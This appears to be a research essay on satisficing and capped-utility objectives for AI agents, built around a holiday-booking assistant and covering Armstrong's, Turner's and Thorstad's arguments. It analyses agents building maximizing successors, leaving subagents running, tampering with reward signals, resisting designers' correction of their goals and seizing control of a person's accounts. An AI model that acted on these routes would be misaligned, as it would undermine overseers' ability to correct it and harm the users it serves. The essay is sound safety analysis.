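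*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more extreme argument. A summary for general readers in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describes an agent whose reward is a number between 0 and 1 that it sees through a camera. Once the agent controls the number, it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans", so it competes with people for all the energy on Earth. This conclusion assumes that the agent can gain that much power and that it plans far ahead. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia (caring only about the near future) as a possible remedy, although they have concerns about it. An assistant that books holidays and cannot seize energy falls far short of these assumptions, but it could still spend too much of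 somebody's money on insurance.

### Capping the probability too

A designer can also put a limit on certainty, by using a cap both inside and outside the average:

min(E[min(bits, 3)], 2.85)

If the person ends up with either 3 bits or none, the assistant gains nothing by raising the probability of 3 bits above 0.95. Plan Y still scores 0.3. This is a case of Kim and colleagues' general formula, with one cap on each result and another on the average.

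*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that can follow a similar rule. The designer gives the agent a range of acceptable averages, and the agent chooses a policy whose expected total falls within that range, without maximizing anything. If the target is an average of 3 bits, plans X and Y both qualify. The designer can instead set a target for the probability of an event. If the person must have at least 3 bits with probability 0.95 or more, only X qualifies.

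Dima and colleagues also suggest preferring actions that reduce the variance of the total, which would favour X too. But variance is a poor guide to shortfalls, because a plan that leaves the person with either 3 or 10 bits has a high variance even though both amounts are enough.

One objection in the comments on *Only optimize to 95* is that the broom's estimate will change as it learns more, so it might destroy everything around the cauldron and build a device to keep the probability at exactly 95%. Asking for "95% or more" removes the reason to lower a probability above 95%, but the broom could still try to keep its estimate from falling. A reply under Armstrong's post similarly argues that an agent that must never let its expected utility drop below a target could blind itself or switch itself off to avoid bad news.

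Under the double cap, value rises steadily up to 2.85, so the broom still has a reason to raise the probability from 50% to 55%. Another objection, that it would have no such reason, applies to a rule that gives 1 point at 95% and nothing below.

The double cap has its own drawback, because the assistant stops valuing safety above 95%, just as it stops valuing surplus options. It will take a plan that saves the person a penny but lowers their chance of keeping 3 bits from 99.9% to 95%. If it accepts an independent 5% risk of permanent loss every day, the person is more likely than not to have lost their options after two weeks, so the target has to apply to the whole period rather than to each day. Even then, the assistant can meet the target with a plan that makes no attempt to restore the person's options in the 5% of cases where they are lost.

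## Whether the assistant would build or become a maximizer

A capable assistant could meet its target by creating a successor, an agent that does the job in its place. It could write the successor from scratch or rewrite its own program. A limit on the assistant's reward for options does little for the person if the successor has no such limit.

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that satisficers are prone to producing successors of this kind. His satisficer is an expectation satisficer whose utility, U, can keep growing. The argument has three steps:

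1. A maximizer of U secures at least as much expected U as a satisficer would in the same position.
2. For an agent that can improve itself, creating a maximizer may be easy, while working out its own plan for reaching the target may be hard.
3. Creating a maximizer and leaving the plan to it can therefore be the easiest way to reach the target, so a satisficer may do it.

Armstrong concluded that people should expect satisficers to be about as dangerous as maximizers, unless designers can forbid every version of this move.

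### Does a maximizer do at least as well?

A maximizer always picks whatever gives the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes picks something lower. One reader objected that a satisficer can be more cautious. For example, it might accept 20 options for certain over a 90% chance of a million. Armstrong replied that this caution is why it is worse at securing expected U. He is right, because the first step is only about average U, but a person might still be better off with the 20 options.

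Armstrong himself mentions one exception to this step, that other agents may penalize an agent for being a maximizer. Suppose a maximizer would leave a person 10 options, but there is a 30% chance that the person finds out it is a maximizer and stops it halfway, with 4 options. The maximizer then leaves 8.2 options on average (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4), so a satisficer that leaves 9 without alarming anyone does better. A maximizer with false beliefs can also do worse than a satisficer with true ones.

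Another reader pointed out that an agent may have several targets, and that maximizing one quantity can make it miss its target for another. Armstrong answered that the targets can be combined into one by taking whichever quantity exceeds its target by the least. Among the holiday plans, if the assistant must save at least £500 and leave at least 2 bits, plan C meets both targets exactly and every other plan falls short on one, so a maximizer of the combined measure picks C. When outcomes are uncertain, the combined target is stricter than the two separate ones, because a surplus of savings in one outcome can't make up for a shortage of options in another.

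The first step also depends on what U is. Armstrong's satisficer has an uncapped U, with the target added separately. One commenter compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can switch the law off whenever he likes. If the cap is part of U, as it is with an inside cap, the assistant already maximizes U.

### Is a maximizer easy to create?

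*Mild optimization*, a reference page on AIs that do a task without overdoing it, points out that many steps in an agent's reasoning involve choosing from a ranked list. Taking the top item is as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficer could therefore become more like a maximizer one step at a time, without deciding to build a new agent.

It is harder to know that a powerful successor will do what its builder intends. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies limits from computability theory to the tools developers use to check a modified AI, such as test suites and automated reviewers. It argues that searching through many candidates instead of certifying one doesn't avoid these limits if the process that proposes the candidates can adapt to the checks.

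But an expectation satisficer doesn't need to be certain that a successor will work. Suppose a successor works with probability p, and leaves the person 10 options if it works and 1 if it doesn't. The average is 1 + 9p, so a satisficer with a target of 9 accepts the successor if p is at least about 0.89, and one with a target of 5 if p is at least about 0.44. A modest target makes the satisficer less demanding about everything, including the reliability of what it builds. An agent that had to prove each change beneficial before making it, like the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, would build far fewer successors.

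### Permission and motive

The first two steps show that creating a maximizer would often meet the target, but not that a satisficer would prefer this to other ways of meeting it. A satisficer that can meet the target by booking a holiday could do that instead.

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes two properties. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent that thinks as it does, and reflectively stable if it would build only agents that think that way. By his account, an expectation satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it may also approve of building a maximizer. A paperclip maximizer is stable in what it values, since it builds only other paperclip maximizers.

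Armstrong goes further and says that in some situations a satisficer isn't consistent, because it has to become something else to reach its target. His evidence is an example by a commenter called BruceyB, which he added to his post.

### A game show with options

In the original example, the satisficer is a game show contestant who wants paperclips. Here the prizes are a person's options, and the satisficer aims for an expected 9 of them. If it loses a coin toss, the person gets 8 options. If it wins, it can take a plan that leaves 9, or turn that down and get one that leaves 10.

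A satisficer that wins the toss takes the 9 because it meets the target, whereas a maximizer would wait for the 10. The satisficer can foresee its choice before the toss, so it expects only 8.5.

| | Remains a satisficer | Becomes a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Options if it loses the toss | 8 | 8 |
| Options if it wins the toss | 9 | 10 |
| Expected options | 8.5 | 9 |
| Expected value of min(N, 9) | 8.5 | 8.5 |

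The satisficer can reach the target only by becoming a maximizer, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. The example works only if the target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. At 8.5 or lower, the satisficer can stay as it is, and above 9, neither agent can reach the target.

In the last row, utility is min(N, 9), with the cap applied to each outcome. The tenth option adds nothing, so both agents have an expected utility of 8.5 and the motive for self-rewriting disappears. But the agent also loses nothing by rewriting itself, so the slightest advantage or disadvantage decides whether it does.

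If the cap is applied after averaging, the assistant still has a motive to bind its later choice. An assistant that maximizes min(E[N], 9) scores 8.5 before the toss if it will later take the 9, and 9 if it will later take the 10. Once it has won the toss, both plans score 9, so it will take the 9 if that plan earns even slightly more task reward. Before the toss, it would therefore give up as much as half a point of task reward to commit itself to taking the 10.

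It needn't become a maximizer to do that. Adding a single instruction, to turn down the first plan after a win, has the same effect. Some readers observed that a satisficer wouldn't have to rewrite anything if it chose a whole strategy at the start and stuck to it, as in updateless decision theory. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. One reply was that it does so only when nothing less than maximizing reaches the target. If several strategies are good enough, it can still pick among them by whatever rule it used before.

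### Three successors for the holiday assistant

Unlike the game show, the holiday assistant has a task. With a hard cap at 2 bits and λ = 3, it picks plan C, which saves £500, leaves four places open and scores 11. Suppose it can build a successor with the same skills and let it choose the plan. The assistant scores each possible successor by the plan it expects that successor to choose, using the assistant's own objective.

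| What the successor maximizes | Plan it picks | Score by the assistant's objective | Does the assistant have a reason to build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full capped objective | C | 11 | Neither for nor against |
| The person's options, without limit | A | 6 | A reason not to |
| The task reward alone | D | 9 | A reason not to |

The assistant and the first successor are both maximizers with the same aim, so the assistant wouldn't become a different kind of agent by turning into the successor. Forethought similarly points out, about its own proposal for risk-averse AIs, that valuing each further gain less is compatible with maximizing expected utility. If the successor is more skilled, the assistant has a reason to build it. This isn't entirely reassuring, because a more skilled successor would also be better at driving up the probability of keeping 2 bits, or at finding options that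 are easy to provide but that the person can't use.

Armstrong's argument would lead us to fear a successor that maximizes options without limit. Here, that successor books nothing and leaves all 16 places open. The assistant won't build it, because it gets no credit for keeping more than four places open and would lose £500 of savings. This reason comes from the task reward. Once the holiday is booked and there is nothing left to save, the assistant loses nothing if an agent keeps adding options, as long as at least four remain, so it is indifferent again.

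Even then, risk can bring the reason back. Suppose plan Y, the gamble from the comparison of inside and outside caps, had an 11% rather than a 10% chance of leaving 30 bits. It would average 3.3 bits, so an agent that maximizes expected bits would pick it over plan X's certain 3. An assistant with an inside cap would have a strong reason not to hand over to that agent, but one with an outside cap would have no objection.

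The third successor, which maximizes only the task reward, seems to me the most likely of the three to cause trouble. It scores 9 in the table only because plan D conflicts with keeping options. If the cheapest trip were refundable, plan D would also leave all 16 places open, and the task-only successor would pick the same plan as the assistant and tie with it. It is also simpler because it never measures anyone's options, so it may well be cheaper to build and run. An assistant that considers only this one booking would then have a reason to build it.

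An assistant that considers later bookings may decide differently. Suppose the simpler successor saves 0.1 points once, and each booking has a probability q of being like the original one, where handing over loses 2 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per booking, the expected total loss is 20 × 2q = 40q, so the assistant refuses to build the successor if q is above 1 in 400. If it underestimates how often saving money conflicts with keeping options, it will hand the person over to an agent that doesn't count options at all.

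Greater skill can also make up for the wrong aim. If a task-only successor could find a trip that saves £1,200 and leaves one place, it would score 12, more than 11. An equally skilled successor with the full objective would score at least 12, so the assistant prefers the task-only version only when it takes fewer resources or the full-objective version isn't available.

An expectation satisficer treats these successors differently. If its target is a total of at least 8, it accepts the full-objective and task-only successors. If its target is 6, it accepts all three. Armstrong's conclusion holds for this agent. It may give up its own aim even when it gains nothing, because the result still meets its target.

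### What building costs

For the maximizing assistant, any penalty for building a successor breaks ties in favor of doing the job itself. If building one lowers the score by 0.5 points, a successor with the same aim and skills scores 10.5, while the assistant would score 11 on its own. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) builds this tie-break into its definition of a self-modifying agent, which changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement. The paper's reason is that the effort would otherwise be pointless.

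Penalties do much less to stop a satisficer from building a successor. If the satisficer's target is 8, the task-only successor still meets it, with a score of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5.

Penalizing the assistant for effort, to make it lazy, can give it a new reason to delegate to a successor. Suppose the assistant loses 0.01 points for every hour of its own computing. It loses 1 point if it spends 100 hours planning the holiday itself, but only 0.05 points if it spends 5 hours building a successor to plan it, even if the successor then computes for 10,000 hours. If the penalty also covers the successor's hours, the assistant loses about 100 points by delegating, so that reason disappears.

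*Can we just make it lazy?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument against lazy AI. It describes a person who hates work, sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind, and hands it all their work. An AI that merely doesn't mind whether it does the work itself or builds a harder worker might also build one, because that gets the job done about as easily.

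Counting the successor's effort thoroughly is difficult. *Mild optimization* notes that even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state, so a rule against creating optimizers must specify how much optimizing is too much. In *Unoptimised vs anti-optimised* (2015), Armstrong argues that removing an agent's drive to optimize isn't enough, because creating a subagent can be a small action with enormous effects. The design has to push against optimizing, both precisely and in general. He considered this the reason that safe satisficers are so hard to design.

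### A successor that keeps running

An assistant may build a successor to complete a task, and the successor may keep gathering resources after the assistant has no more use for it. One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thought this was the main danger, because a simple way to reach a target is often to build a "minion" that gathers as many resources as it can.

Whether the assistant prevents this depends on how long its reward lasts. Take the earlier assistant that gets 30 points for finishing at once, 10 for the task and 20 for the options the person still has afterwards (at γ = 0.95). Now suppose a leftover successor has a 1% chance per step of destroying those options for good. The 20 points fall to

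1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99) = 16.8

If the later steps count, the assistant loses 3.2 points by leaving the successor running, so it would give up to that many points to switch the successor off or to build one that stops by itself. If its reward ends with the task, as is common in training, it loses nothing and has no reason to do either. An expectation satisficer with a target of 25 would leave the successor running in both cases, since it still gets 26.8 when the later steps count.

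Crediting remaining options therefore also gives the assistant a reason to care what its successors do after the task, but only until discounting makes later outcomes negligible.

### When an agent keeps its own aim

The holiday example assumes that the assistant can predict what a successor would do and judges the result by its present objective. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove how much depends on this. They consider an agent that can change its own policy or utility function at any step, and distinguish three ways in which it might evaluate the future:

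- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best move is to adopt a utility function that gives full marks to everything. A hedonistic assistant could set its threshold to 0 bits and count every person as having enough.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in charge. It sees no difference between one self-modification and another, so it may replace itself with anything, including an agent that damages its own hardware.
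- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the modified agent would act. If it starts with an optimal policy, every policy that it changes to will also act optimally by the original utility function.

The third result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* relied on the rule that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, and it showed only that a safe optimal policy exists. Everitt and colleagues drop this rule and show that all optimal policies are safe in this sense.

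The theorem is reassuring about an assistant with a cap inside the average. It assumes that utility is a discounted sum of scores between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows the consequences of modifying itself. A bounded task reward plus capped bits can be rescaled to fit. The theorem doesn't cover an assistant with a cap outside the average, because min(E[bits], c) isn't an average of scores for individual outcomes. In the game show, such an assistant has a reason to change itself.

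A hard cap also weakens the theorem's guarantee that a successor will be "optimal by the original utility function", because a successor can take away any number of surplus options and still count as optimal by tying with the best one. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that changes what it perceives instead of what it values. In the paper's example, a chess program with realistic evaluation won't rewrite its utility function to count every game as won, but it might tamper with the chessboard software that reports the wins.

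The drawback of this stability, as Everitt and colleagues point out, is that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct its utility function. At λ = 4 with a cap at 2 bits, the holiday assistant picks plan C, which scores 13. If the designer learns that four places aren't enough and raises the cap to 3 bits, the assistant will pick plan B in future, which scores only 10 by its present objective. Preventing the correction is therefore worth 3 points to the assistant, and a designer is likely to get a threshold wrong the first time. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which still relies on the 2016 results, concludes more broadly that an agent can come to treat the people who set its goals as part of the environment to influence.

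Researchers call a property "tiling" if an agent passes it on to its successors. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for several kinds of expected-utility maximizer. A capped-utility maximizer is an expected-utility maximizer, unlike an expectation satisficer. This is one more reason to cap the utility of each outcome before averaging.

### Aiming for an interval

If satisficers permit maximizing because they have no upper limit on utility, an obvious fix is to add one. Armstrong explored this in 2017, in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*. His doubly bounded satisficer acts to keep the expected value of its utility U between two bounds, q and r. In general it won't turn itself into a maximizer of U, since that could push expected U above r.

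A companion post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, explains how satisficing with an interval differs from ordinary satisficing. An ordinary satisficer gives a plan a score of 1 if its expected utility reaches the target and 0 otherwise. This score never falls as expected utility rises, so if any plan is acceptable, the one a maximizer would choose is too. With an interval, the score rises and then falls, so a maximizer's choice may be unacceptable. The hard cap, min(bits, c), also never falls as bits increase, so the option term alone can't give the assistant a reason against adding options, though the rest of the objective can.

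Even so, the doubly bounded satisficer can become a maximizer of another function. Suppose it knows exactly what each plan leads to. Define U′ as 1 if U lies between q and r, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes U′ picks a plan that puts U between q and r, which is all the doubly bounded satisficer requires. The satisficer can therefore turn itself into a U′-maximizer and still meet its own requirement.

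A doubly bounded satisficer and a U′-maximizer can judge the same plan differently under uncertainty. Suppose the interval is 9 to 11 options, and a plan leaves either 1 or 19 with equal probability. The satisficer accepts the plan because the average is 10. The U′-maximizer gives it a score of 0 because neither result is inside the interval. But the U′-maximizer would go to great lengths to make sure of landing between 9 and 11, because more effort could always make success slightly more likely. The enchanted broom keeps fetching water for the same reason.

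When outcomes are uncertain, the doubly bounded satisficer's behavior depends heavily on where its interval lies. In Armstrong's example, it chooses between two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its utility U is the number it picks. If the interval is a narrow band around 1/2, choosing at random is good enough. If it is a narrow band around 2/3, the agent has to pick the larger number nearly every time, as a maximizer of U would. If the band lies between these two, the agent can pick the larger number when both are above 1/2 and choose at random otherwise. The post gives the average for this rule as 19/48, but it is 25/48, because the larger of two numbers above 1/2 averages 5/6, which makes the total 1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4. No natural utility function has this rule as its maximizing policy, so the correction doesn't affect Armstrong's point.

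In an example adapted from the companion post, three plans would leave a person with 1, 6 and 11 options, and the agent wants the average to be between 5 and 7. One plan is removed at random, and the agent picks from the other two. If it always picks the plan with the most options, the average is (6 + 11 + 11)/3 = 9.3, which is too high. Any other consistent ranking of the plans also gives an average outside the range. The agent can succeed by choosing 1 over 6, 6 over 11 and 11 over 1, which gives an average of exactly 6. Those preferences are circular, so no maximizer has them. Picking between the two remaining plans at random also works.

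Armstrong doesn't recommend the design. In the comments he calls it highly unstable and expects it to quickly turn itself into something else. It also fails to rule out the extreme plans it was meant to prevent, because the agent can follow one and add deliberate inefficiency to bring the average down. Plan Y in its original form, with a 10% chance of 30 bits, satisfies an interval from 2.5 to 3.5. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* starts from a related aim, which is to make the expected value of some variable equal a given number. That aim would need further requirements to exclude such plans.

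### Evidence from current AI models

All of these arguments concern idealized agents. In a February 2026 forum post, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, Jemal Young thought it unrealistic that models would develop such goals by trying to remove every doubt about whether a task was finished. The models he had seen did a job well enough and stopped, and he wrote that the idea of becoming a maximizer to reduce uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far".

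One reply was that models stop because of limitations, such as losing track of long tasks, and that a more capable model with the same values would maximize. Another was that many goals, such as being helpful, have no natural end. Young answered that developers already train models to be helpful, and these models stop without trouble.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training a model to be lazy would make it only superficially lazy. They concede that developers could penalize a model for overdoing things, at considerable expense, but doubt that the laziness would survive as the model became capable enough to cure cancer, because "push the world in this direction" is a simpler structure for a planner than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder". They present this as a lesson from past research and don't report an experiment.

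Young's observation is evidence, but mostly about whether models pursue certainty. A model that stops at "good enough" might still hand a job to a program that optimizes harder, because that was the quickest way to finish. Nobody in the discussion cites a test in which a model had that choice.

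## What happens when many plans leave enough options

Armstrong argued in 2011 that satisficers tend to become maximizers, but in 2015 he wrote that the real problem with them is that their behaviour is undefined. Nothing in a satisficer's instructions tells it to do only the minimum needed to reach its target, though people picture it doing so.

In Armstrong's example, an agent's utility grows with the number of paperclips it makes, and its target is an expected utility of 0.5. In one minute it can press a button that makes one paperclip, which is enough to meet the target. Until then it can do almost anything and still meet it. It could rewrite itself as a program that only presses buttons, turn itself into a paperclip maximizer, or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. It could also write a giant piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, make people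 on Reddit think of creative ways to press a button, and use the best one. Armstrong concluded that a designer who wants a satisficer to have little impact has to build that in deliberately.

One reader asked why the agent would do any of these things without gaining utility from them. It doesn't need to gain anything, because all these plans reach the required 0.5. Another reader suggested counting computing time in the utility function. The agent would then have a reason to press the button and stop, but it would be a maximizer with a more complicated aim.

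Armstrong's list shows what the target allows, which is much more than a real program is likely to do. Most programs would find the button long before they found the cream cheese. But that depends on how the program searches, so someone who knows only its target can't predict what it will do. Similarly, when several plans leave a person enough options, someone who knows only that an assistant has a hard cap can't predict which plan it will choose.

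### Three objectives, five plans

To see when plans tie, we can add a careless plan E to the four holiday plans. It saves £200 and leaves four places open. Plan B also saves £200 but leaves eight places open, and plan C also leaves four places open but saves £500, so E is no better than either of them on savings or on places left open.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Best plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
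| Savings, in hundreds of pounds | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 | |
| Places left | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 | |
| Only options count: min(bits, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | A, B, C and E |
| Savings + 3 × min(bits, 2) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 8 | C |
| Savings up to £200 + 3 × min(bits, 2) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | B, C and E |

If the assistant values only options, it is indifferent between all plans that leave at least four places. If it also values an uncapped task reward, it picks plan C. Its behaviour is then well defined, although it will give up surplus options to save an extra penny. Two plans still tie if they save the same amount and both leave enough places, even if one leaves four and the other twelve.

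If the designer also caps the task reward, the ties come back. In the last row the assistant counts savings only up to £200, so it scores the careless plan the same as the two better ones. Capping both rewards doesn't always cause a tie. If savings counted up to £500, only plan C would reach both limits. But a more capable assistant can think of more plans, and more of them are likely to reach both limits.

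Many task rewards are unintentionally capped. If an assistant gets 1 point for booking a trip and 0 for failing, all successful bookings that leave enough options score the same.

### What picks the plan

When several plans tie for the highest score, a detail of the program determines which one the assistant chooses. Suppose the assistant values only options, checks the plans in alphabetical order and remembers the best one so far. If it replaces that plan only when it finds a higher score, it ends up with plan A and books nothing. If it also replaces that plan when it finds an equal score, it moves from A to B to C, rejects D and ends up with E. In many programming languages, these two rules differ by one character, ">=" instead of ">".

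Uncertainty can break some of these ties in the person's favour. Suppose each place has an independent 10% chance of being fully booked, and the assistant caps each outcome before averaging. Plans C and E then score about 1.82 bits, because they have no spare places. Plan B scores 1.9998 and plan A very nearly 2. The assistant has a good reason to leave eight places rather than four, but hardly any reason to leave sixteen rather than eight. A small error in its estimates could reverse its preference for sixteen over eight, just as it could with the tiny differences on the ceiling curve.

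A designer could also let the assistant choose at random. If each choice were equally likely, the assistant would pick the careless plan one time in four when only options count and one time in three when both rewards have caps.

When many plans leave enough options, a trained assistant's choice among them is likely to depend on habits it picked up in training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple for treasure. They expect that if the reward were constant, the bias of the training method would produce agents that never leave the first room. That would be harmless, but only because the agent starts in that room and leaving it is hard to learn. An assistant that had learned to make non-refundable bookings might keep making them after they stopped earning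 it any reward.

Language models learn from human-written text, so they may fill the gaps in a target with ordinary human judgement. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model can supply limits that nobody wrote down, but a model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of what it would do during a long task.

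### Preventing good for no reason

Philosophers have found a similar fault in satisficing as a moral theory. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) argues that several versions of the theory all allow people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose that rescuing ten people counts as good enough, and a lifeboat is about to pick up twenty. Someone who turns the lifeboat away and rescues only ten of the twenty has done enough by this standard.

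An assistant with a hard cap at 2 bits could likewise destroy 1,020 of a person's 1,024 options without changing its score.

How many options the assistant could destroy depends on whether "enough" is a fixed level, as with a hard cap, or a share of the best available. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, calls these absolute-level and comparative satisficing. If the assistant had to leave 80% of the largest possible number of options, it could destroy only 204 of the 1,024.

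Bradley's objection matters here only if the surplus options have value, and they have none if the person can already attain all their goals. But a threshold is usually a rough estimate of what someone needs, and in that case some of the options above it will have value.

Most people who accepted the moral theory would still let the lifeboat through, because they also care about the other ten passengers. An assistant whose only objective is capped option value has no such concern, so the outcome depends on whatever breaks the tie between plans.

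Some defenders of satisficing say that people may do less than the best only when doing more would be a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that these versions fail too. He asks defenders to show that satisficing is needed to solve some problem, and to find a version that doesn't permit "the gratuitous prevention of goodness".

In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell (2019) offers a version meant to avoid this fault. As Slater describes it, the theory limits how much effort morality can demand, but requires people to do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are making. Turning the lifeboat away is then wrong, because letting it through takes no more effort. Slater still finds the theory unsatisfactory.

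Chappell's condition would be useful because it would require an assistant to leave 1,024 options alone if doing so took no more work than cutting them to four. He limits effort because willpower is hard for people, and an assistant has no comparable burden. But a designer has a different reason to limit effort, which is to stop the assistant from adding options when that would set back the person's task. That reason plausibly answers Bradley's first demand. The hard cap alone doesn't meet the second, so the designer also needs a rule for choosing among tied plans.

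Such a rule would still allow the assistant to give up the options to save the person a penny, because that wouldn't be gratuitous. To prevent this, the designer has to give the surplus options some value.

### A satisficer that chooses at random

Turner has studied what a satisficer does if chance fills the gap that Armstrong pointed out. The satisficer in his paper with Tadepalli accepts every plan whose expected utility is at least a target t and picks one of them at random, each with the same probability. For any set X of plans,

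probability of choosing from X = number of acceptable plans in X / number of all acceptable plans

If no plan is acceptable, they set this to zero.

Turner gives the example of a robot that can take a cherry, an apple or a banana. Suppose it values one fruit at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0, and its target is 3. There are six ways to assign these values to the fruits, which we call relabellings of the same utility function.

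| Apple | Banana | Cherry | Acceptable fruit | Chance of apple or banana | Chance of cherry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Apple, banana | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Apple, cherry | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple, banana | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple, cherry | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Banana, cherry | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Banana, cherry | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The robot is more likely to take an apple or banana under two relabellings, and never more likely to take the cherry. Under the other four, the two outcomes are equally likely. (A caption in the paper gives two-thirds as the share of relabellings that favour the larger set for all four decision rules in its table, but for satisficing the share is one-third.) If the target is 7, only the fruit worth 10 is acceptable, so the robot is more likely to take an apple or banana under four relabellings and the cherry under two.

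Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose a set B of plans contains n copies of a set A, meaning that n different ways of swapping outcomes each turn A into part of B without disturbing the other copies. Suppose also that the swaps leave the full list of available plans unchanged. Then, for every utility function, at least n times as many relabellings make a satisficer more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A.

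The proof works by swapping values. Suppose the target is 7 and the cherry is worth 10, so the robot takes the cherry. If we swap the cherry's value with the apple's, the robot takes the apple, and if we swap it with the banana's instead, the robot takes the banana. So we can match every relabelling that favours the cherry with two that favour the larger set, without matching any relabelling twice.

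The robot can choose from B less often even when B contains more plans. Suppose it can take a cherry for certain or choose between two bags. One bag has a 70% chance of holding an apple and a 30% chance of holding a banana, and the other has these chances reversed. Two of the three fruits are worth 10, the third is worth nothing, and the target is 8. If the cherry is the worthless one, the robot takes a bag. If the apple or banana is worthless, neither bag is worth more than 7 on average, so the robot takes the cherry. It therefore takes the cherry in two cases out of three, although there are two bags and only one cherry.

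Turner and Tadepalli use Pac-Man to connect the result to power. A ghost kills him if he goes one way, but he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes the other. He must stay alive to reach the larger set of outcomes, and an agent that stays alive keeps more options open. They prove that the same tendency holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available plans, including a rule that always picks the worst plan.

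Choosing an outcome at random is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that presses random buttons will probably achieve very little, but one that picks a random outcome and then competently brings it about may first need money, access or protection from being switched off.

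### Whose options the theorem counts

The paper's result for maximizers that break ties at random fits the hard cap more closely than its result for satisficers. If the assistant values only options and some plan is certain to leave at least 2 bits, a capped maximizer and a satisficer choose in the same way. But if a person can have at most three places, a satisficer with a target of 2 bits has no acceptable plan, while the capped maximizer leaves all three places.

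The sets in the theorem contain outcomes that the assistant can bring about, while the assistant's utility depends on the options that each outcome leaves the person. Taking over somebody's bank account would let the assistant bring about many more outcomes, but most of them might leave the owner with fewer choices.

Suppose the assistant can bring about any of 1,010 outcomes with certainty. It must take control of the person's accounts to reach 1,000 of them, but not to reach the other ten. Five of the 1,000 and eight of the ten leave the person at least 2 bits. A random satisficer then has 13 acceptable outcomes and takes control with probability 5/13, or 38%.

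Averaging over all relabellings of its utility function makes every outcome equally likely and raises the figure to 1,000/1,010, or 99%. But almost all these relabellings describe strange assistants. Many assign maximum utility to outcomes that leave the person one option and zero utility to outcomes that leave sixteen. The designer chose one function, under which taking control usually makes an outcome unacceptable.

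That doesn't make the designer's assistant safe, because a 38% chance of taking over somebody's accounts is far too high. If 500 of the 1,000 outcomes left the person enough options, the chance would be 500/508, or 98%. The risk depends on the share of acceptable outcomes that involve the assistant taking power, and we can't get that share from the theorem.

The share also depends on how the designer counts outcomes. If the assistant treats each wording of a confirmation email as a separate outcome, a booking with a hundred possible emails gets a hundred times the probability of a booking with one.

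For a trained assistant, it also matters whether changing the reward would change the behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so moving the rewards can't make it go further. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, and they expect rewards to redirect it easily. They speculate that as training methods improve, agents will become easier to redirect and so more likely to seek power. This argument is about what most rewards would produce, so a designer who has settled on one reward can learn little from it about that particular assistant.

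### Thorstad's criticisms and a partial reply

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of the earlier theorem on which this work builds, which concerns agents that follow optimal policies. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of those values would change its behaviour. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him rob her. If we add blackmail and murder as options, many more rearrangements favour crime, but he is hardly any more likely to be a criminal.

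He grants that training could give an agent the wrong values, but he argues that the errors wouldn't resemble random swaps. The same seems true of an assistant with a hard cap. A designer might well set the threshold too low, or use a measure that counts a lamp's 1,024 useless shades as options. Both are serious mistakes, and we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely either is.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and that a theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. He accepts that choosing a good reward may be difficult, but says this needs its own argument.

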